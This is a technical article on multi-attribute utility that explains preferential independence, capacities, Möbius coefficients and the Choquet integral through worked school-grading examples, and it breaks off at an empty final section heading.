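# Interaction between criteria in multi-attribute utility: capacities, Möbius coefficients and the Choquet integral

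## Additive weighting and the preferences it cannot represent

A multi-attribute utility function combines an option's performance in several respects into one overall number. Decision analysts use such functions to compare job candidates, office sites, drugs in development and public projects. Usually they score each option in each respect, multiply the scores by weights and add the results. Because addition treats each contribution as separate, it cannot represent synergy, where two strengths together add more than the sum of what each adds alone, or redundancy, where two strengths partly duplicate each other and together add less. A family of models can represent both by giving a weight to every group of criteria as well as to each single one. The best known is the Choquet integral, named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet. The case for these models rests on preferences that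 additive weighting cannot represent, but some of the standard examples are weaker than they appear.

### From attributes to an overall score

An option is anything the decision maker might choose, and an attribute is a property on which options differ, such as commuting time or floor area. Because attributes come in different units, the analyst needs a value function for each one to convert its level into a score, usually from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) uses a scale of 0 to 100 in its examples. If a regional project may create anything from 200 to 1,000 jobs, a straight-line value function gives 600 jobs a score of 50. Office space needs a curve, because each extra square metre adds less value beyond about 250 square metres. *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2010)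 uses "criterion" to mean an attribute together with its value function.

The weighted mean combines the scores u₁, …, uₙ on n criteria as

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Each weight has a concrete meaning. The number w₁ is the overall score of an option, often an imaginary one, that is fully satisfactory on criterion 1 and has a score of 0 on all the others.

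The additive value model is more general. It ranks options by

V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ),

where x₁ is the level of attribute 1, and v₁ can be a function of any shape. Setting each v equal to a fixed score times a fixed weight gives back the weighted mean. The difference lies in what the analyst may adjust. With a weighted mean of given scores, only the weights are free. In the additive value model the curves are free too, and Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, use this to answer the complaint that addition is arbitrary: the analyst chooses the functions precisely so that their sum reproduces the decision maker's preferences.

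A product of positive terms ranks options exactly as some sum does, even though it may look like a model of interaction. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that taking the exponential of V turns the sum into a product without changing any comparison between options. The choice between the two forms matters only when the numbers must represent more than a ranking, for instance when they have to reflect how much better one option is than another, or when the analyst wants to average them over uncertain outcomes.

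### Preferential independence

Every additive value model requires preferential independence. A set of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the preference between any two combinations of levels on that set does not depend on the levels at which the other attributes are fixed. When this holds for every set of attributes, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. An additive model requires this because an attribute on which two options have the same level adds the same term to both sums. The term cancels, so the shared level cannot affect the comparison.

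The practical test in *Multi-criteria analysis* is whether you can score the options on one criterion without knowing their scores on any other. In the manual's example of a failure, a person's enjoyment of a trifle may depend on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge. If it does, no weighted sum of the amounts will rank trifles correctly. Bouyssou and Pirlot use the example of a meal described by its main course and wine. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so their preference between the wines depends on the dish.

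The meal example violates even the weakest version of the condition, which Bouyssou and Pirlot call weak independence. This version concerns one attribute at a time, and preferences over exam marks normally satisfy it, because a higher mark in physics is better whatever the other marks are. These preferences may still violate the full condition, since the trade-off between physics and literature marks can depend on the mark in a third subject.

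Sources seem to disagree on whether mutual preferential independence is sufficient for an additive model. Marichal, in *An axiomatic approach of the discrete Choquet integral* (2000), calls it necessary but not sufficient. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Dyer and Smith discuss a 1998 study by Parnell and colleagues, in which project teams agreed on the shape of each value function (linear, concave, convex or s-shaped) before the analysts weighted and added them. Smith asked whether mutual preferential independence was enough to ensure additivity, and Dyer said it was, with a qualification about value functions that analysts define separately for each attribute.

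Both positions are right once one counts the attributes. With three or more attributes that affect the preference, and levels that vary finely enough, mutual preferential independence does guarantee an additive value model. With only two it does not. Take levels a, b, c of one attribute and p, q, r of another, and suppose the decision maker is indifferent between (a, q) and (b, p), and also between (c, p) and (a, r). In an additive value model these ties mean

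v₁(a) + v₂(q) = v₁(b) + v₂(p),
v₁(c) + v₂(p) = v₁(a) + v₂(r).

Adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms gives v₁(c) + v₂(q) = v₁(b) + v₂(r), so (c, q) and (b, r) must also tie. This requirement is the Thomsen condition. Someone who always prefers more to less on both attributes satisfies preferential independence but can still violate the Thomsen condition.

### A balanced option against two specialists

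A common complaint about the weighted mean is that it lets a strength offset a weakness. Ponraj and Kreinovich, in *How to Compute an Overall Grade for a Class* (2026), describe a student who scores 100 on the theoretical half of a computing course and 60 on the practical half. The average of 80 suggests to an employer that the student programs well, but the student's programming is unsatisfactory.

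Grabisch and Labreuche give an example of preferences that a weighted mean cannot represent. A balanced option scores (0.4, 0.4) on two criteria, and two specialists score (1, 0) and (0, 1). The decision maker prefers the balanced option to either specialist and is indifferent between the specialists. A weighted mean gives the specialists overall scores of w₁ and w₂, so the indifference requires both weights to be 0.5. Each specialist then scores 0.5 and the balanced option scores 0.4, so the weighted mean ranks the balanced option last.

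That rules out a weighted mean of these scores, but an additive model still works if each score first goes through a further curve v that runs from v(0) = 0 to v(1) = 1 and rises steeply at the start, so that v(0.4) = 0.6. With equal weights, the balanced option now scores 0.6 and the specialists still score 0.5. Any curve with v(0.4) above 0.5 works; the square root, for example, gives about 0.63. The decision maker's choices can then be explained by diminishing returns on each criterion, without any interaction. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention a shopper with the same pattern of preferences, who would take three pairs of trousers over three jackets but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. A model that gives each type of garment a fixed value per item cannot explain this, but an additive value model can if the fourth pair of trousers is worth less than the first.

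Grabisch and Labreuche can reply that their scores are already the output of value functions. On their scale, 0 stands for a completely unsatisfactory level and 1 for a perfectly satisfactory one, so an analyst with good grounds for a score of 0.4 may not replace it with 0.6 just to make the sum come out better. Choices among the three options don't provide such grounds, but a judgement about the size of improvements would help. Under addition, raising criterion 1 from 0 to 0.4 adds the same amount whether criterion 2 is at 0 or at 0.4. A decision maker who finds that improvement worth much more when criterion 2 is at 0.4 is describing synergy, which no curve applied to one criterion at a time can represent.

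Another well-known example has a similar gap. In *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making* (1996), Grabisch imagines a school that weights mathematics, physics and literature in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2. Student A has marks of 18, 16 and 10 out of 20, student B has 10, 12 and 18, and student C has 14, 15 and 15. The weighted means are 15.25, 12.75 and 14.62, so A comes first, although the school prefers C, who has no weak subject. Grabisch puts C first by assigning weights to groups of subjects as well. But an ordinary weighted mean with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 also puts C first: C gets 14.7, A 14.2 and B 13.8. No weighted mean can put C first while giving each science more weight than literature, as the school insists.

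### A reversal that no curve can repair

A stronger case needs a preference that changes direction when a shared mark changes. Suppose a school marks students out of 20 in the same subjects and compares these four:

| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 12 | 16 |
| B | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| D | 8 | 14 | 14 |

The school prefers A to B and D to C. The students in each pair have the same mathematics mark and differ only in that one scored two marks higher in physics and the other two marks higher in literature.

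Let f, g and h be any functions at all of the marks in mathematics, physics and literature. If an additive value model fitted the school's preferences, both of these lines would hold:

f(18) + g(12) + h(16) > f(18) + g(14) + h(14),
f(8) + g(14) + h(14) > f(8) + g(12) + h(16).

The term f(18) appears on both sides of the upper line and f(8) on both sides of the lower one. Cancelling them makes g(12) + h(16) both greater and smaller than g(14) + h(14), which is impossible. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the functions, so curved value functions or different weights would not remove the contradiction. A product of positive terms, one for each subject, fails too, by the argument about exponentials. A Choquet integral with suitable group weights reproduces both judgements.

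The school's view is sensible. Physics partly duplicates mathematics, so a good physics mark is worth less when the mathematics mark is higher. For a student with 18 in mathematics, a good physics mark mostly confirms a scientific ability the school already knows about, while two more marks in literature add new information. For a student with 8 in mathematics, physics is the main remaining evidence of scientific ability, so the school gives it priority.

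Published versions of the example differ only in subjects and numbers. In *Using Choquet integral in Machine Learning*, Bouyssou, Couceiro and colleagues describe a dean who cares more about language than statistics when a student has 16 in mathematics, and more about statistics than language when the student has 6. They show that a weighted mean cannot represent these judgements, because the weight of statistics would have to be both below and above that of language. Marichal describes an examiner who puts algebra ahead of probability for students with 19 in statistics and reverses the order for students with 11. Marichal's conclusion is broader: no additive model can fit these preferences.

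Analysts have ways to keep an additive model. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many writers blame failures of independence on poorly chosen attributes, and *Multi-criteria analysis* recommends merging two dependent criteria into one. The school could combine mathematics and physics into a single criterion of scientific ability and add literature to that. The merged model fits, provided that two extra physics marks raise the science score by more at 8 in mathematics than at 18. The interaction is then inside the science score, and someone still has to specify how the two marks combine there. The manual also suggests setting a minimum standard. If the school rejected everyone with less than 10 in mathematics, students C and D would be excluded and the reversal would disappear, but a reversal between mathematics marks of 18 and 12 would remain. The example shows only that a reasonable person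 can judge as this school does; how often real decision makers do so is an empirical question.

### Correlation, dependence and interaction

Three different things are easy to confuse in the school example: students with high marks in mathematics tend to have high marks in physics, the school's preference between physics and literature depends on the mathematics mark, and the school regards mathematics and physics as partly the same merit.

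Correlation is a property of the pool of options. Anyone can compute it from the table of scores, and it changes when a different group of students applies. Redundancy and synergy depend on what the decision maker values, and Marichal observes that no one can tell from the scores whether criteria can replace or complete each other. Yet Marichal also holds that a positive correlation between two criteria must be modelled by giving the pair less weight than the sum of its members' weights, and Grabisch argues similarly from the fact that students who are good at mathematics are usually good at physics. This inference needs a further premise about what the school values. If the school wants one underlying ability and treats both marks as evidence of it, correlated marks are partly duplicates. But if it wants mathematicians who can also do physics, the correlation is no reason to discount either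 mark.

Criteria can be correlated even when preferences over them are independent. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that scores new compounds on commercial value and on the unmet medical need they would serve. The scores are correlated because widespread and serious diseases make for large markets. If two compounds have the same cost, financial return and performance on every other criterion, but one meets a greater medical need, a company that prefers that compound values medical need for more than the money it brings in. Including both criteria is therefore not double counting. Preferences can also be dependent when the criteria are uncorrelated. Among the flats in a city, closeness to a bus line and closeness to a tram line may be uncorrelated, but a tenant who only needs some way into the centre gains little from having both.

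Preferential dependence concerns only order. It occurs when some preference between levels changes with the fixed levels of other attributes. Synergy and redundancy compare amounts, so they require scores whose differences are meaningful. The decision maker in the balanced-option example may see synergy between the two criteria without any preferential dependence, because when more of each is always better, changing the level of one cannot reverse preferences on the other. The gourmet's preferences show a dependence that group weights cannot represent. The Choquet integral never falls when a score rises, so it needs a value function that ranks the wines the same way for every dish, and the gourmet has no such ranking. The analyst has to redefine the attributes, for instance by scoring how well the wine suits the dish. The students' reversal is an intermediate case, in which the trade-off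 between subjects changes although the order of levels within each subject stays fixed. Interaction models are useful for this kind of preference.

### Origins

The mathematics began in potential theory, the study of gravitational and electric fields, rather than in decision making. The Newtonian capacity of a body measures how much charge it can hold at a given voltage. In *Theory of capacities*, Choquet (1954, often cited as 1953) asked whether defining capacity from inside and from outside gives the same result for a very broad class of sets. The capacity of two bodies together can be less than the sum of their separate capacities, so Choquet made a systematic study of non-additive set functions.

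In 1974 Michio Sugeno introduced fuzzy measures, his name for capacities. According to Marichal's *Aggregation of interacting criteria by means of the discrete Choquet integral*, Sugeno wanted to express human subjectivity, so he replaced additivity with the weaker requirement that a group's weight never falls when a member is added. Ulrich Höhle then proposed using Choquet's integral with these measures, and Toshiaki Murofushi and Sugeno later rediscovered the idea.

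Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) became the standard work on value trade-offs and on the independence conditions behind additive models. David Schmeidler brought the Choquet integral into decision theory in the 1980s, with axioms for choice under uncertainty, where possible states of the world take the place of criteria. Its use with several criteria developed mainly in Japan, where from 1985 researchers applied fuzzy integrals to the quality of wood, printed colour images, loudspeaker design and public attitudes to nuclear energy, using methods that Grabisch describes as rather intuitive and ad hoc. Murofushi supplied some of the missing theory in 1992 and 1993, with a measure of each criterion's overall importance and, with S. Soneda, a measure of the interaction between two criteria. In a 1996 survey, Grabisch presented this work to operational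 researchers in Europe, where it was still little known. He also warned that the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and that no one had yet found a fully satisfactory way to identify them all.

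## Capacities and Möbius coefficients: weights for groups of criteria

A capacity gives a weight to every group of criteria. Write N for the set of all criteria, ∅ for the group with no members and μ(A) for the weight of a group A. A capacity has to satisfy two conditions:

- Boundaries: μ(∅) = 0 and μ(N) = 1.
- Monotonicity: μ(A) ≤ μ(B) whenever B contains every criterion in A.

Monotonicity means that adding a criterion to a group never lowers the group's weight. The weights of the single criteria need not add up to 1, as they must in a weighted mean. Three criteria form eight groups. The boundary conditions fix two of the weights, so the analyst has to choose the other six.

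Grabisch and Labreuche (2004), in *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA*, interpret μ(A) as the overall score of a binary alternative, an option that scores 1 on every criterion in A and 0 on all the others. A weight in a weighted mean already has this meaning for a single criterion, and the capacity extends it to groups. An analyst can therefore obtain each weight by asking the decision maker to rate such an option from 0 to 1, for example a student with perfectly satisfactory marks in mathematics and physics and a completely unsatisfactory one in literature. Monotonicity then requires only that a student never gets a lower overall score for doing better in a subject. Few real options are this extreme, however, and Grabisch and Labreuche accept that people may find binary alternatives unnatural to judge.

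### The school's weights

For the school that prefers well-balanced students, Grabisch gives mathematics and physics weights of 0.45 each and literature 0.3, which keeps the school's original ratio of 3 : 3 : 2. The two sciences overlap, so together they get 0.5 instead of their sum, 0.9. Literature with either science gets 0.9, more than their sum of 0.75, because the school wants to favour students who are good at both and such students are uncommon. All three subjects together get 1. Rarity, like correlation, is a reason to adjust a group's weight only if the school values the combination.

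Another way to understand these numbers is as a mixture of pass-or-fail rules. In Grabisch (2016), *Remarkable polyhedra related to set functions, games and capacities*, a theorem due to Richard Stanley implies that every capacity is a weighted average of capacities whose weights are all 0 or 1. One mixture that gives the school's weights is:

| Rule for passing a student | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one subject is satisfactory | 0.3 |
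| At least one science is satisfactory | 0.15 |
| At least two subjects are satisfactory | 0.05 |
| Literature and at least one science are satisfactory | 0.4 |
| All three subjects are satisfactory | 0.1 |

A student who is good only at mathematics passes under the top two rules, whose shares add up to 0.45. A student who is good at both sciences also passes under the third, which brings the total to 0.5. The rule that requires literature and a science has the largest share, which is how the weights reflect the school's preference for balanced students.

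### Additive, supermodular and submodular capacities

A capacity is additive if μ(A ∪ B) = μ(A) + μ(B) for any two groups A and B with no criterion in common, where A ∪ B is the group that combines them. The weight of every group is then the sum of its members' weights, as in a weighted mean. The capacity is superadditive if μ(A ∪ B) is always at least μ(A) + μ(B) for such groups, and subadditive if it is never more. The school's capacity is neither, since the two sciences together weigh 0.5, which is less than 0.45 + 0.45, while mathematics and literature together weigh 0.9, which is more than 0.45 + 0.3.

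Grabisch associates superadditivity with synergy and subadditivity with redundancy, but warns that groups of three or more criteria are more complicated. With three criteria, a superadditive capacity can contain redundancy. Suppose an examiner accepts any candidate who passes at least two of three tests. Each single test has weight 0, and every larger group has weight 1. This capacity is superadditive because no group weighs less than the sum of its separate parts. But for a candidate who has already passed test 1, tests 2 and 3 are perfect substitutes, since passing either is enough and passing both adds nothing.

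A stricter condition excludes such cases. A capacity is supermodular if, for all groups A and B, including overlapping ones,

μ(A ∪ B) + μ(A ∩ B) ≥ μ(A) + μ(B),

where A ∩ B is the group of criteria that A and B share. It is submodular if the opposite inequality always holds. The examiner's capacity is not supermodular: if A consists of tests 1 and 2 and B of tests 1 and 3, the left side is 1 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 1.

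Game theorists call supermodular functions convex. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) cites Lloyd Shapley's 1971 proof that a function is convex exactly when the amount a member adds to a group never shrinks as the group grows. Supermodularity thus excludes redundancy between two criteria whatever other criteria the option satisfies, and submodularity excludes synergy in the same way. The examiner's capacity is not supermodular, because test 2 adds 1 to test 1 alone but nothing to tests 1 and 3 together. The school's capacity is again neither supermodular nor submodular.

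### Losses instead of gains: the conjugate capacity

Each weight μ(A) measures how far an option rises from 0 when it satisfies the criteria in A. One can also start from a perfect option and ask how far it falls when it fails on those criteria. The conjugate capacity μ* gives the answer:

μ*(A) = 1 − μ(N∖A),

where N∖A contains all the criteria outside A.

For the school, the conjugate weight of mathematics is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and that of literature is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Literature has the smallest weight of the three subjects, 0.3, when it is a student's only strength, but a perfect student loses five times as much by failing literature as by failing mathematics. Neither 0.3 nor 0.5 alone therefore measures how important literature is to the school. The loss is larger for literature because no other subject can replace it, whereas physics still provides evidence of scientific ability when mathematics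 is missing.

An additive capacity equals its conjugate, because each criterion counts the same whether the option gains or loses it. The converse is false, since the examiner's two-out-of-three capacity also equals its conjugate but is not additive. The conjugate of a supermodular capacity is submodular, and vice versa. When criteria strengthen each other, losing them together lowers the value by less than the sum of the separate losses, because an option can lose their joint benefit only once.

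### From weights to Möbius coefficients

The weight of a group combines what its members contribute separately with what they add or lose by being together. Möbius coefficients separate these parts. The coefficient m(A) is the part of the weight of A that the coefficients of its smaller subgroups do not account for. For a single criterion it equals the weight. For a pair i and j it is

m(ij) = μ(ij) − μ(i) − μ(j).

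For a larger group, the analyst subtracts the coefficients of all its smaller subgroups from its weight. The Möbius transform does this for every group at once:

m(A) = Σ (−1)^|A∖B| μ(B), with the sum over all groups B contained in A.

The exponent |A∖B| is the number of criteria in A that are missing from B. The formula adds μ(B) when this number is even and subtracts it when the number is odd. For three criteria, subtracting the three pair coefficients removes the pair weights but adds each single weight twice, since each criterion belongs to two pairs. Subtracting the single coefficients then removes each single weight once, leaving it with a plus sign.

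Applied to the school, the formula gives these results:

| Group | Weight μ | Conjugate weight μ* | Möbius coefficient m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Physics | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Literature | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mathematics, physics | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.4 |
| Mathematics, literature | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Physics, literature | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15 |
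| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.3 = −0.1 |

The inverse transform recovers the weights by plain addition:

μ(A) = Σ m(B), with the sum over all groups B contained in A.

The weight of mathematics with literature, for example, is 0.45 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.9. All seven coefficients add up to 1, the weight of the full set. Weights and coefficients contain the same information, so an analyst can specify a capacity with either. A coefficient works like a bonus or penalty that an option receives only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. A student who is good at both sciences gets 0.45 for each and a penalty of 0.4 for the overlap.

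### What the coefficients of pairs and triples mean

A positive pair coefficient indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy, at least while the other criteria are at 0. The extremes are easiest to see with only two criteria, where the pair has weight 1. In *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, Grabisch and Roubens describe a decision maker who considers satisfying one criterion as bad as satisfying neither. Both single weights are then 0, and the pair coefficient is 1. Another decision maker considers satisfying one criterion as good as satisfying both, so both single weights are 1 and the coefficient is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

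With more criteria, the synergy or redundancy of a pair may depend on the rest of the option. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, define the interaction between i and j in the presence of a group T as

μ(T with i and j) − μ(T with i) − μ(T with j) + μ(T).

When T is empty, this is the pair coefficient. For mathematics and physics, it is −0.4 if the student is bad at literature and 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.5 if the student is good at literature. The two subjects are therefore slightly more redundant for a student who is good at literature.

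The difference between −0.5 and −0.4 is −0.1, the coefficient of the triple. The other pairs change by the same amount. The interaction between mathematics and literature falls from 0.15 when physics is at 0 to 0.05 when it is at 1, and the interaction between physics and literature changes in the same way with mathematics. The coefficient of a triple is therefore the change in the interaction between any two of its criteria when the third goes from 0 to 1. In the school's case, the negative coefficient makes the redundancy of the sciences a little stronger and the synergy between literature and each science weaker, so a negative value does not show that the three criteria duplicate one another. A pair coefficient describes the interaction only when all other criteria are at 0, so interaction indices average over the other cases as well.

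### Negative coefficients and monotonicity

A Möbius coefficient can be negative because it corrects a sum that may be too large. For example, the single weights of the two sciences add up to 0.9, but the school thinks the pair deserves 0.5, so the pair's coefficient is −0.4. The weights themselves cannot be negative, because they start at 0 for the empty group and never fall as criteria are added.

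These corrections can be larger than any weight. Under the examiner's two-out-of-three rule, each single criterion has a coefficient of 0 and each pair has a coefficient of 1. The three pairs add up to 3, so the triple needs a coefficient of −2 to bring the total weight back to 1. Grabisch and Miranda (2015), in *Exact bounds of the Möbius inverse of monotone set functions*, proved that −2 is the lowest possible value for a triple and 1 the highest, correcting bounds they had published earlier. The range for a group of four is −3 to 3, and for a group of twelve it is −462 to 462. A large coefficient for a large group may therefore mostly cancel the coefficients of smaller groups, so its size is a poor guide to how much the group matters.

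Monotonicity does limit the coefficients, but through their sums. When a criterion i joins a group, the weight rises by the coefficient of i plus the coefficients of all the groups that i forms with members already there. A set of coefficients gives a monotone capacity if, for every group A and every criterion i in A,

Σ m(B) ≥ 0, with the sum over all groups B that contain i and lie within A.

The boundary conditions become m(∅) = 0 and a total of 1 for all coefficients. It is enough to check one criterion at a time, since any larger group can grow from a smaller one in single steps. For physics there are four sums to check:

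- alone: 0.45
- joining mathematics: 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05
- joining literature: 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6
- joining both: 0.45 − 0.4 + 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.1

None of these is negative, although two of the four coefficients that involve physics are. Mathematics and physics each have a weight of 0.45 on their own, so the coefficient of the pair can fall to −0.45, at which point physics adds nothing to mathematics. A lower coefficient would reduce the score of a student who is good at mathematics for also being good at physics.

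Supermodularity has a similar test, which Tiwary (2026) states in terms of coefficients in *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games*. The interaction between any two criteria must be at least 0 in the presence of every group of other criteria. Both pairs that include literature pass, with interactions of 0.15 without the third criterion and 0.05 with it. The science pair fails, with −0.4 and −0.5. If only single criteria and pairs have non-zero coefficients, it is enough to check that every pair coefficient is at least 0. Once groups of four can also have non-zero coefficients, the test is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of criteria grows.

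A capacity with no negative coefficients always passes both tests, as Dehez notes for games. But analysts cannot require this in general, because it would rule out redundancy between any two criteria.

### A bonus for satisfying all three criteria

In the school example, most of the interaction is between pairs, and the triple adds only a small correction. *Learning Preference Models with Sparse Interactions of Criteria* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2023) gives an example in which all the interaction comes from the triple. Three criteria have single weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The pairs have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, each the sum of its members' weights, so all the pair coefficients are 0. The full set has weight 1, but the single weights add up to 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is the coefficient of the triple, a bonus for options that satisfy all three criteria.

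When the third criterion is at 1, any two of the criteria have an interaction of 0.4. A pair coefficient of 0 means only that two criteria do not interact when the others are at 0. An analyst who asked only about options that satisfy one or two criteria would find additivity and might wrongly conclude that the criteria do not interact.

The conjugate of this capacity looks more complicated. Its weights for single criteria are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, because an option that fails one criterion loses that criterion's own weight and the whole bonus of 0.4. An option that fails the first two loses 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is less than 0.5 + 0.6 because it loses the bonus only once. Each pair in the conjugate therefore has a coefficient of −0.4, and the triple has 0.4. The original capacity has four non-zero coefficients and its conjugate has seven, though each determines the other. How simple the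 interactions look therefore depends partly on whether the analyst counts gains or losses.

### The same coefficients in other fields

In cooperative game theory, the members of a group are players, and the function gives the amount that each coalition of players can earn by working together. John Harsanyi introduced the Möbius coefficients in 1959 as dividends. A coalition's dividend is its earnings minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions within it. A negative dividend is a loss that the members share. Not every game is a capacity, because all the players together need not earn exactly 1, and in some games a coalition can earn less when a player joins.

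The Möbius coefficients are called masses in belief-function theory, which Glenn Shafer developed to represent incomplete evidence. There, the members of a group are possible answers to a question, and the group's mass measures the evidence that the true answer is in the group, without favouring any member. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens also match the weights to a belief function and the conjugate weights to a plausibility function. Masses cannot be negative, so the capacity with the triple bonus is a belief function, but the school's capacity is not because it has at least one negative coefficient.

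The coefficients also appear in algebra. Peter Hammer and Sergiu Rudeanu showed that any function of variables that take only the values 0 and 1 has a unique expression as a sum of products. If M, P and L are 1 for a satisfactory subject and 0 otherwise, the school's weights are the values of

0.45M + 0.45P + 0.3L − 0.4MP + 0.15ML + 0.15PL − 0.1MPL.

The numbers in front of the products are the Möbius coefficients. Replacing each product with the smallest of its variables gives the same values when every variable is 0 or 1, because the product and the minimum are then equal. They can differ for scores in between, such as 0.6, so the group weights alone do not determine the overall score of a student with such marks.

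## How the Choquet integral computes an overall score

A capacity fixes the overall score of any option that fully satisfies some criteria and does not satisfy the others at all. Most real options satisfy at least some criteria only partly. To score them, the Choquet integral divides their criteria scores into layers, multiplies the thickness of each layer by the weight the capacity gives to the group of criteria whose scores reach that layer, and adds the results.

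### Sorting the scores and weighting each rise

The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the option's scores from lowest to highest.
2. Take the rise from each score to the next, starting from 0.
3. Multiply each rise by the weight of the group of criteria whose scores reach the top of it.
4. Add the products.

In symbols, let u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎ be the sorted scores, set u₍₀₎ = 0, and let G₍ᵢ₎ be the group of criteria with scores of at least u₍ᵢ₎. The overall score is

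U = Σ (u₍ᵢ₎ − u₍ᵢ₋₁₎) μ(G₍ᵢ₎), with the sum over i from 1 to n.

Student A in Grabisch's school example has 18 in mathematics, 16 in physics and 10 in literature. All three marks reach 10, and the three subjects together weigh 1, so the bottom layer adds 10. Only the two sciences go on to 16. They weigh 0.5 together, so this rise of 6 marks adds 3. Mathematics alone covers the last 2 marks and weighs 0.45, which adds 0.9 and brings the total to 13.9. With the same capacity, Grabisch obtains these scores for the three students:

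| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Calculation | Choquet integral | Weighted mean (3 : 3 : 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 10 | 10 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.45 | 13.9 | 15.25 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 18 | 10 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3 | 13.6 | 12.75 |
| C | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14 × 1 + 1 × 0.9 | 14.9 | 14.625 |

Student C now comes first, as the school wanted, mainly because A's lead in the sciences counts for much less. But a weighted mean with enough weight on literature gives the same order, so this example does not refute additive weighting.

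The reversal between physics and literature does refute it. With the same capacity, the Choquet integral puts the first student in this table above the second and the fourth above the third, as the school does:

| Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Calculation | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 16 | 12 × 1 + 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.45 | 16.5 |
| 18 | 14 | 14 | 14 × 1 + 4 × 0.45 | 15.8 |
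| 8 | 12 | 16 | 8 × 1 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 14 | 14 | 8 × 1 + 6 × 0.9 | 13.4 |

Tied scores can be sorted in any order, because the rise between them is 0. Sorting requires a common scale, on which 14 in physics and 14 in literature mean equal satisfaction.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, motivate dividing an option into layers with the example of a decision maker who prefers a balanced option to two specialists. They give each criterion a weight of 0.3 and the pair a weight of 1, so the balanced option, which scores 0.4 on both criteria, gets 0.4 and each specialist gets 0.3. An option with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 is neither balanced nor a specialist. They treat it as the sum of two imaginary options, one with 0.2 on both criteria and one with 0 and 0.6. These are worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the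 option gets 0.38, just below the balanced one. The method assumes that a layer's value is proportional to its height and that the values of successive layers add up. Neither assumption follows from the group weights, so a decision maker could accept the weights and still reject either assumption.

### The same score from minima or maxima

Choquet's own definition uses an integral instead of a sum. For scores that are not negative, Lovász (2025), in *Choquet extension of non-monotone submodular setfunctions*, gives it as

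U = ∫ μ(criteria with a score of at least t) dt, with t running upwards from 0.

With finitely many criteria, the weight inside the integral changes only when t passes one of the scores, so the integral equals the sum of rises times weights. It also leads to a formula that needs no sorting. At level t, the weight of the group that reaches t is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all the groups inside it. A group G lies inside it as long as t is no higher than the lowest score in G. Each coefficient therefore counts over a range of levels whose length is that lowest score, which gives

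U = Σ m(G) × (lowest score in G), with the sum over all groups G.

For student A, the formula gives

The overall score is 0.45 × 18 + 0.45 × 16 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.4 × 16 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 13.9.

Taking the minimum lets the coefficients act as bonuses and penalties even when criteria are only partly satisfied. Student A has 18 in mathematics and 16 in physics, so the penalty of 0.4 applies to the 16 marks that the two subjects have in common. The last 2 marks in mathematics incur no penalty because they are above the physics mark.

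One can also calculate the overall score by subtracting a student's loss from the perfect score of 20. At any level up to 20, the weight of the subjects that reach it is 1 minus the conjugate weight of those that do not. Adding over all levels shows that the loss is the Choquet integral of the shortfalls, calculated with the conjugate capacity. Student A falls short by 2, 4 and 10 marks. The shortfall is at least 2 marks in all three subjects, at least 4 in physics and literature, and 10 in literature alone, so the loss is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.55 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.1 and the overall score is 20 − 6.1 = 13.9, as before. Herin (2025), in *Learning Preference Models*, states the same relation with negative scores in place of shortfalls.

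Applying the minimum formula to the shortfalls turns every minimum into a maximum, because the smallest shortfall in a group belongs to its highest score. If m* stands for the Möbius coefficients of the conjugate capacity, the result is

U = Σ m*(G) × (highest score in G), with the sum over all groups G.

For the school, m* is 0.1 for each science, 0.5 for literature, 0.5 for the pair of sciences, −0.05 for each of the other pairs and −0.1 for all three subjects. Student A's score is 1.8 + 1.6 + 5 + 9 − 0.9 − 0.8 − 1.8 = 13.9. The redundancy of the sciences, which was a penalty on the lower science mark in the minimum form, is here a large positive weight on the higher one. Both descriptions fit a school that mainly wants evidence of scientific ability from either science.

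### One weighted mean for each ordering

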